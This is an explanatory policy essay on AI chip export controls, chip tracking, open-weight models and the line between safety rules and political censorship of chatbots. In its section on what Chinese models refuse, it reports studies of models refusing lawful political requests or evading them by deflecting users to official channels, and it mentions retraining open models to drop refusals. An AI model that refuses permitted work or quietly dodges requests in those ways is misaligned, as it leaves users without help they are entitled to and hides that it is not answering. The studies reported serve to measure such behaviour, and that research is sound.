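In December 2026 Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chip smuggling. He answered questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Afterwards Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, which Huang had previously denied (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

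Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove that the rest went to China, and Huang testified that he did not believe they had. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, after inspections gave Huang's staff the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia says it had received no formal warning from the government.

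If these accounts are right, the main failure was poor follow-up. Officials and Nvidia both had reasons for concern by mid-2025, and comparing shipments with the machines on site takes no new technology. But the sales continued until the seller chose to stop. A control that depends on what the seller believes about a customer gives the seller a reason not to ask many questions.

The controls have still probably had a large effect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total. Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more without the controls, although the Chinese government has also restricted some imports. American policy on legal sales may matter more than smuggling from now on. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 on most calculations, so a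 million H200s sold legally would provide more computing power than the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

### Checks on cloud customers

A developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Epoch AI noted that in April 2026 this was generally lawful even for Chinese customers, unless they were on a sanctions list or the use was prohibited. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, complained at the December hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

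The Commerce Department has now written remote-access rules concerning Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to apply them to its customers worldwide. Sanctions screening already exists, and the remote-access rules are just starting. A broader requirement that cloud providers identify who is behind every large rental and report training runs above a threshold is still a proposal.

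Banks have long had to identify their customers, and cloud companies could do much the same. A provider can check a customer's identity and count the chips and hours without reading any data. This answers the privacy objection, which is that businesses put confidential data on rented computers because they trust the provider not to look at it. Renting 29,000 chips for 100 days is unusual enough to notice from the bill, so a rule could leave ordinary customers alone. Enforcement is harder when a provider is outside the United States and owns its chips outright, because Nvidia can refuse to sell it more chips but cannot take back the ones it has.

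### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would make missing chips easier to notice. A computer at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the computer times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 3 milliseconds of sending the message, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

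Nvidia first built location verification as an optional software update that would show which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It now offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November 2026 it told "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States that they must use it. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and uses signal delay and other data to track their location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location checks are therefore in use, but on a small share of the world's AI chips.

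Nvidia's service collects data only from machines whose operators run its software. A smuggler would not run it, so the usual sign of a missing chip is that its reports stop. Reports also stop when chips break or data centres lose their connections, so somebody has to investigate and be able to stop further sales.

The security objection is that a tracking feature might let outsiders spy on a chip or switch it off. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip, citing claims that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Checking a chip's location by timing its reply doesn't require the ability to shut it down. But software that runs on many of the world's AI chips would be an attractive target for hackers, and foreign buyers may not believe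 assurances from an American company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says Nvidia's concern is this loss of trust, which could cost it sales.

Industry groups also doubted that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia's own rollout removes much of the doubt about feasibility, but it has not yet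 shown that the method works against an owner determined to defeat it.

### Checking what a chip is doing

A chip's location doesn't show whether a developer is using it to train a forbidden model in an approved building. To detect that, an inspector would want evidence of what the chip is computing. Part of the technology exists. NVIDIA explains that in Fleet Intelligence, a chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result, which a remote service compares with the values it expects. The check runs daily on the two newest generations of chip. It shows that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but not whether it is training a model or doing other work, such as weather forecasting.

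Attesting to the workload itself is still a proposal. In one design, the chips would sign a record of how much work they did and, periodically, a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. An inspector could rerun a small part of the training and check whether the fingerprints matched. The developer would have trouble passing off one run of 10²⁶ operations as many small, unrelated jobs.

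Workload records raise a bigger privacy problem than location does, because details of a training run are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The designs are meant to limit this by revealing totals and fingerprints instead of the model. Another worry is political: once a chip can prove what it is computing, a government may ask for one that blocks certain computations, and people who trust the present government with that power may not trust the next one.

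### Chip security in Congress

Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require companies to equip exported AI chips with a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examined a draft of the bill that excluded consumer hardware and did not require a kill switch.

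A House committee passed a weaker version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the texts. The first deadline for securing chips moved from 180 days after enactment to a year. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those requirements could be four years away. Inspections are one option among several, and the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise visits, which the PIP case showed to be a weakness. Its best feature is a duty to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, which would stop companies from ignoring chips that no longer respond.

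On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House version includes three chip bills, the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the package would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make businesses track their chips, and require the Commerce Department to license remote access. A former White House official told them it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

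The House had not voted on the text when it came out, but a vote was possible that week. Passage looks likely because members of both parties support the chip measures and Scott endorsed them on the day of the Huang hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the final text keeps the March deadlines, exporters may not have to secure their chips until the end of 2027.

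### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls can recall a published model. Users of an open-weight model can download its trained parameters, run it on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed model by about three months, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cyber capabilities, the area that worries governments most at the moment. These comparisons leave out models that developers have not released, so the gap between open-weight models and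 the most advanced ones is larger.

Suppose a law makes the leading American developers put strict safeguards on any model that can break into hospital computers, and a developer outside the law's reach releases a model with the same ability six months later. For those six months, anyone who wants that ability has to get past a company that can monitor requests and close accounts. After that, they can download a model that has it.

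Some people conclude that control is futile. They argue that the law deprives honest customers of a useful tool, drives some of them to Chinese models, and delays criminals by only a few months. The law could even shorten the lag. If each closed model spent three months under review while other developers carried on as before, all of Raschka's gap would disappear.

Others answer that a delay is worth having if defenders use it. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. If a lag of six to seven months applied to its skill at breaking into computers, software companies would have had until October or November to find and fix flaws in their products before anyone could download a comparable model. A few companies have each new ability first, and they can watch how people try to misuse it and warn everyone else. A review might also slow the followers somewhat, because some of them train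 on the leaders' outputs and would have to wait for those.

How much a delay achieves depends on how long the danger would last without it. Keeping an ability from attackers for the first six months prevents about half of the exposure if defenders need a year to make it harmless, but only a twentieth if it would remain dangerous for ten years. Software flaws are often closer to the first case, although hospitals can be slow to install updates. Help with making a biological weapon is closer to the second, because a country cannot develop and stockpile treatments for every possible disease in six months. So the argument for delay is fairly good for hacking but weak for biology, where preventing publication would matter more and much of the protection may have to come from controls on laboratory materials.

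Rules can still reach some uses of a published model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100s. Most people who want to run such a model will have to rent machines, and a government can require the companies that rent them out to watch for misuse. Those companies cannot monitor smaller models that people run on their own desktop computers. A government could also forbid its own developers to publish weights that fail a danger test, though that would invite a challenge from people who regard weights as speech, and would not bind foreign developers, such as those in Beijing.

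### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover models that a developer keeps for itself. These may be the most capable in existence, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that they can do harm without being released. For this reason, two of the bills in Congress would cover internal use.

Training computation is a useful trigger here, because a developer uses it whether or not it sells the model. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has and how much electricity it uses can tell that a very large training run is possible and ask about its purpose. To tell whether the company is training one large model or running a thousand copies of an old one, the regulator also needs access to records and staff, which auditors have had difficulty getting. Protection for employees who report dangers probably matters more for unreleased models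 than for any others, since no customer or outside researcher will notice that something is wrong.

### Moving abroad

A developer might also move abroad to avoid a law, but this is hard if it wants to sell its products, because a law can apply to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. The EU AI Act does this, so an American developer with European customers would gain nothing under it by moving from California to Dubai. The developer would also need engineers willing to move and, for many places, a licence to take advanced chips there.

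A developer's threat to move is more serious if it doesn't need customers in the country it is leaving, such as when it has a rich backer or a friendly government. A fine has little effect on a company with no assets that the country can seize. Export controls may be the only American rules that still affect such a company, and they become less effective as other countries learn to make chips. This is one reason for the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A ban on exporting American equipment achieves less if the buyer can get the same machine from an allied country.

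### The case for international rules

American states replaced their differing boiler rules with a single code, and supporters of international AI rules want a common code for the gravest dangers. An epidemic started with help from a model in a country without rules would spread to other countries. Common rules would also weaken the argument that regulation makes a country fall behind, because a three-month review doesn't reduce a country's lead if its rivals' models have to wait as long.

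Under a future international agreement, each government would want proof that the others were complying, and counting chips is the obvious way to check. But the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 45 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. An inspector working from export records could not tell whether China had declared all of its chips. Smuggling therefore undermines such an agreement as well as present controls. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it, partly so that a treaty could build on it. The March text of the Chip Security Act made that record optional.

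China would also have to accept the method of counting. After its complaint about the H20, it is unlikely to trust a tracking system that an American company designed and runs, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese one. Nvidia has published its monitoring software's code for others to examine, but it still owns the service that receives the data. A treaty would need hardware and software that both sides could take apart and test, and would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

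## How to tell safety rules from control of content

Safety rules and rules that control content can look almost identical on paper, and China's national standard for chatbots contains both. A country that could find every large cluster of chips and inspect every model trained on one would be well placed to keep nerve-gas recipes from the public, but it could use the same inspectors, question lists and pass marks to block criticism of its leaders.

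The word "censorship" can cover both safety rules and control of content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use it for content restrictions that a government forces companies to carry out. By that definition, a ban on nerve-gas recipes is also censorship. People who use the word as an accusation usually mean, more narrowly, that officials are suppressing an idea because they do not want others to hear or believe it.

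A law that stops chatbots from discussing an election is what lawyers call a content-based rule, because it depends on the subject. A law that stops chatbots from criticising the governor is also viewpoint discrimination, because it still allows praise. A law that makes developers delete chat records after 30 days is neither.

### The American test

The leading American case on content rules, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, began when an Arizona church put up signs directing people to its services. The town let residents keep large ideological signs up indefinitely, but signs directing people to an event had to be small and come down within an hour of its end. A lower court had accepted this because the town was not hostile to any message, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, holding that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because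 of its topic or message, and that a harmless motive does not excuse it.

Before *Reed*, a federal appeals court treated a ban on panhandling in Springfield, Illinois, as a rule about subject matter that showed no disapproval of any message. After *Reed*, the same court decided that regulating the topic was enough to make the ban content-based, as an opinion in a case brought by the wireless trade group CTIA (2017) explains. The Supreme Court narrowed *Reed* slightly in 2022, when it let Austin, Texas, treat billboards differently depending on whether they advertised something on the same site.

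The U.S. Supreme Court set out the easier test, for rules aimed at something other than a message, in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card in front of a crowd to protest against the Vietnam War, and the court upheld his conviction by seven votes to one. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. O'Brien* quotes the test's four conditions: the government must have the power to pass the law, the law must further an important interest, that interest must be "unrelated to the suppression of free expression", and the law must restrict expression no more than the interest requires.

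A duty to protect model weights from thieves would easily count as content-neutral, since theft matters whatever the model says. A ban on explaining how to make nerve gas depends on the topic, so under *Reed* it is a content rule, just like a ban on criticising the governor. American courts distinguish the two bans only at the next stage, when the government has to show a compelling reason and a close fit. Preventing a mass poisoning is a compelling reason, unlike protecting the governor's reputation.

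Under *O'Brien*, a law can survive even if legislators passed it to suppress speech. Congress banned the destruction of draft cards in 1965, after protesters started burning them, and the court declined to strike the law down on the basis of what legislators might have intended. A government could similarly pass a neutral-looking rule about a chatbot's data centre because it disliked the chatbot's politics.

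### The test in Article 19

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most countries have joined, allows a government to restrict expression on three conditions. A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids. The restriction must aim to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. It must also be necessary, which the UN committee that oversees the treaty takes to mean that no milder measure would work. Lawyers call these legality, legitimate aim and necessity.

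Under Article 19, a rule is not suspect just because it names a topic, so a narrow ban on nerve-gas recipes is easier to justify. The list of permitted aims is a weak safeguard, because almost any government can describe its critics as a threat to public order. The requirements of legality and necessity therefore have to provide most of the protection. The committee has also said that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army.

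China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but American courts do not enforce it directly.

### China's tests for chatbots

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks in what a model learns or produces. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine more concern discrimination. The others range from defamation and leaked trade secrets to unreliable answers from medical services. The list doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, though instructions for making them would presumably count as a danger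 to people's health.

Developers build banks of questions and test their models on samples from them. The standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Question bank | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample tested | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
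| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, while the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, so the rates are probably less binding. Developers must update the question banks every month. They also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

The 90% mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can fail every question about one risk and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern overthrowing the socialist system, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that fails all 25 and gets everything else right scores 97.5% and passes. The bank of questions that the model must refuse is stricter, because it covers only the political and discrimination risks.

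The questions that a model must answer have to cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a developer cannot comply simply by making the model refuse everything political. The answers also must not harm the national image. Together, the two requirements leave little room for anything but an approved answer, and can in effect make the developer supply the official view.

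Much of the standard would be unremarkable anywhere else. It requires developers to get consent before training on personal information, check models for hidden backdoors, and let users opt out of training on their chats in four clicks or fewer. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. Judged only by its committee and methods, it would look like a fairly ordinary technical standard.

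### Filing with the regulator

A developer that passes its own tests still needs the regulator's acceptance if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this category to most public chatbots. Bit Wise describes the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The developer submits its test results and question sets and gives officials accounts to try the model. If officials dislike what they find, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again. No developer formally fails, but some may repeat this process for a long time.

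Officials had not published what they looked for in these trials, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that controlling content was the top priority. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) also reports that the regulator's audits focused heavily on politically sensitive questions. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that developers had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. That number of questions is at least ten times the minimum in the later standard.

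Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Licensing seems the better word because officials can keep a service offline until it satisfies them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the regulator may also take down public services that have not completed the filing.

The procedure has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing chatbots in large numbers. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. Each live application must display the name of the model it uses and a filing number.

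The government has also shown some flexibility. A draft regulation in April 2023 required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was milder. Under Article 19, an impossible rule is a problem even when its goal is good, because officials can choose whom to punish if every developer is always in breach.

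### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five foreign ones refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

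The overall refusal rate would not have revealed this pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that on a broader set of social issues in mid-2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% to 2.7% of the time, less than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 3.9%. But DeepSeek's refusals clustered on topics such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

A better way to detect political control is to change only one detail of a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China, 24% when they concerned a foreign democracy and 29% when the place was fictional. The models also refused requests to organise people more often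 than requests to express an opinion. Even when the aim was to support the government, they refused 54% of requests to organise and 24% of requests to express an opinion.

When the researchers asked in Chinese, the gap between China and other places was much smaller, partly because the models more often avoided requests without refusing them. About 23% of the answers in Chinese did this, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A limit on refusals could encourage such evasion if inspectors do not count it as refusal.

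Neither study proves that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse. The model released before China's 2023 rules refused least, but that is only one model. Liu and colleagues also found that American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. These refusals may reflect caution rather than censorship, since someone who organises a petition in Beijing may be in danger.

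A government can also influence what models say without testing them. Waight (2026) argues that institutions can shape the material AI systems learn from, such as state-coordinated news, and so affect even systems they do not regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Abolishing the Chinese tests would not remove this influence.

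People can use a test of political opinions to enforce a party line or to expose one. C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, includes questions from a compulsory university course on ideology, according to the China Media Project's *How AI is Tested for Loyalty* (2025). The American State and Commerce Departments have used a fixed set of questions to measure how closely Chinese models follow Beijing's talking points, as Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reports. The American test restricts nobody's speech as long as officials only publish the scores, but it would become a content rule if a law barred the sale of models that score badly.

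### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's definition of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

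The order gives examples of AI output in which ideology overrode accuracy, including one model's pictures that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. An agency that wants a historical illustration could fairly object to such pictures, but a rule requiring historical accuracy would cover them without naming any ideology. The order instead singles out one set of ideas as dogma, so its wording discriminates by viewpoint even though it calls for developers to be neutral.

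In practice the order requires less than its wording suggests. A developer may build in an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it, and can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results. The order sets no test questions or pass mark. A developer that breaks the contract gets time to fix the problem. After that, the agency may cancel the contract and charge the developer the cost of removing the model. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

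The order covers government purchasing, where a demand for "ideological neutrality" would be a modest nuisance. A government has to choose what its own offices say and use, and a tax agency may reasonably refuse a chatbot that lectures taxpayers on politics. Anyone else can still buy the rejected model. The same demand in a licensing law would seriously threaten free speech, because nobody could use a model until an official approved it, and one refusal would keep it from every reader. A ban also applies to everyone, but the government normally has to wait for a violation and prove it in court.

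Federal purchasing can still affect the public. A developer can cheaply write separate instructions for a federal version of its chatbot, but training a second model is expensive, so it may change the model that everyone uses. The order's wording encourages this, since agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles. American law sets some limit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not make private groups adopt an official view on prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. The order also says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on the accuracy of AI systems is more worrying in this respect because it concerns products sold to the public.

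### Weapons and deepfakes

A law might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a virus more contagious. Such a law applies to a particular topic but takes no side in any debate, and the harm happens only if somebody acts on the model's answer. National security and public health are legitimate aims under Article 19, but it is harder to show that the law is necessary. A ban on all answers about viruses would also deny information to students and nurses, and officials should consider milder measures, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, so a strict rule had to be justified by what later models could do.

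A fake sexual image of a real person is an easier case, because it violates that person's privacy even if every viewer knows it is fake. No opinion is at stake, and Article 19 explicitly protects the rights of others. But a rule against such images can still be badly written. America's Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The deadline helps victims, but it may also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures after false complaints.

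Election deepfakes are harder because the feared harm, changing voters' minds, is also the purpose of ordinary political speech. A law against misleading fakes can easily catch parody, as the courts found in California. A rule against impersonating someone to deceive people about when, where or whether they can vote is narrower and easier to defend. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Such a rule doesn't restrict satire, and a judge can check the facts without deciding which candidate deserves to win.

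### Companions, hiring and political balance

Rules about companion chatbots for minors often combine design requirements with limits on content. China's rules of July 2026, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* summarises, require providers to assess how dependent users are and intervene when they show signs of addiction. They also forbid content that endangers national security or spreads rumours. Another country could adopt the requirements on dependence without the bans on content. In the United States, limits on what a chatbot may discuss with teenagers would be harder to defend in court than age checks. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages.

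"Discrimination" can refer to acts or statements, and a law should make clear which it covers. Colorado's law mainly covers acts, such as rejecting a job applicant, while the Chinese standard's nine risks concern discriminatory content, which could include an article or a joke. Rules against biased decisions seldom restrict debate, but rules against biased content can, for example by forbidding an argument about the causes of inequality.

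Political even-handedness looks measurable too. A tester could ask a model for 100 pairs of essays, such as one for raising the minimum wage and one for cutting it. If the model writes 98 of the essays that favour one party's positions and only 70 of the others, it treats the parties unequally. The tester does not have to decide which party is right, just as Liu and colleagues did not have to when they swapped place names.

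Somebody still has to choose the pairs, and their choice can reflect a hidden opinion. Few people would want a model to argue equally well that vaccines are safe and that they are deadly, but many would disagree about which other questions should be exceptions. The American order's two principles can also conflict if the evidence on a question clearly favours one party. A published score for even-handedness would help buyers choose between models, but making the score a condition for release would give officials power over which questions count as open.

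### Labels and watermarks

A label that says "made by AI" seems milder than controlling content, since it tells people where something came from and lets them judge it for themselves. China's rules on visible labels and metadata took effect in September 2025. By the end of the year, regulators were acting against AI-generated content that lacked them, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

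Visible labels and metadata are easy to lose, since anyone can crop out a label and a screenshot usually leaves the metadata behind. Watermarks are meant to last longer because they are part of the content. In one design for text, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model chooses words from the favoured half more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

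In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would fall in the favoured half, give or take 7. A passage with 150 almost certainly carries the watermark, because chance would produce that count less than once in a billion passages. If someone rewrites the passage until only 110 are left, the evidence is nearly gone, because about one ordinary passage in eleven has at least that many. Short texts also give weaker evidence. Fifteen favoured words out of 20 is the same proportion as 150 out of 200, but chance produces it about once in 50 passages. A teacher who checked 500 short answers by that standard would wrongly suspect about ten students.

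Image watermarks are small hidden changes to the pixels, and they have similar limits, since heavy editing can destroy them. A forger may also copy a watermark onto a real photograph to make people doubt it, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. Labels therefore work best with honest users and large companies, and if people come to expect them, an unlabelled fake may seem more believable.

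Laws that require labels pose fairly little risk to free speech if they cover all AI output and the label states only its origin. They are more troubling if they cover only political satire, or if the label says "misleading" instead of "made by AI". Hidden data that identified the user would also endanger people who have good reason to write anonymously.

### Questions to ask about a rule

These cases suggest checking whether a rule's pass mark can be stated without naming an opinion. "Misses at most 2% of urgent patients" can be, but "does not harm the national image" and "does not favour dogmas such as DEI" cannot. This check works badly for rules that suppress all sides equally. A ban on helping anyone organise a petition, for or against the government, names no opinion but would still be a powerful tool of political control. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found come close to such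 a ban.

Another test is whether the harm comes through an act or through persuasion. An answer that helps someone poison a reservoir does harm when that person acts, while any harm from an essay against the government comes only from convincing readers. Officials deserve much less trust when they claim to protect people from being convinced. But a companion chatbot that talks a lonely 14-year-old into suicide also does harm by persuasion, and few defenders of free speech would want the law to ignore that. The listener's age and dependence matter here, as does the fact that the conversation is private and one-to-one.

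Public criteria and a right of appeal let developers and critics see what officials are doing and challenge it. China's filing procedure is weak on both, and so is the unpublished American practice of asking developers to delay releases. Full openness would be a mistake in a test for biological weapons, though, because an attacker could learn from the questions and correct answers, and a developer could train its model to pass. A government could publish the criterion and the pass mark but show the questions only to the judge who hears an appeal. Openness also does not guarantee freedom, since publishing China's 31 risks online does not make the political ones less restrictive.

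Another safeguard is an examiner who does not answer to the government of the day. China's regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, so it can hardly be neutral about criticism of the Party. The American testing centre has a milder form of the same problem because it is part of a cabinet department. Independence is harder to arrange for tests on nerve agents, because only a government laboratory may have the knowledge to judge the answers. An independent examiner also cannot fix a bad law. If the law says that chatbots must not harm the national image, an honest and skilful private auditor will only make the censorship more thorough.
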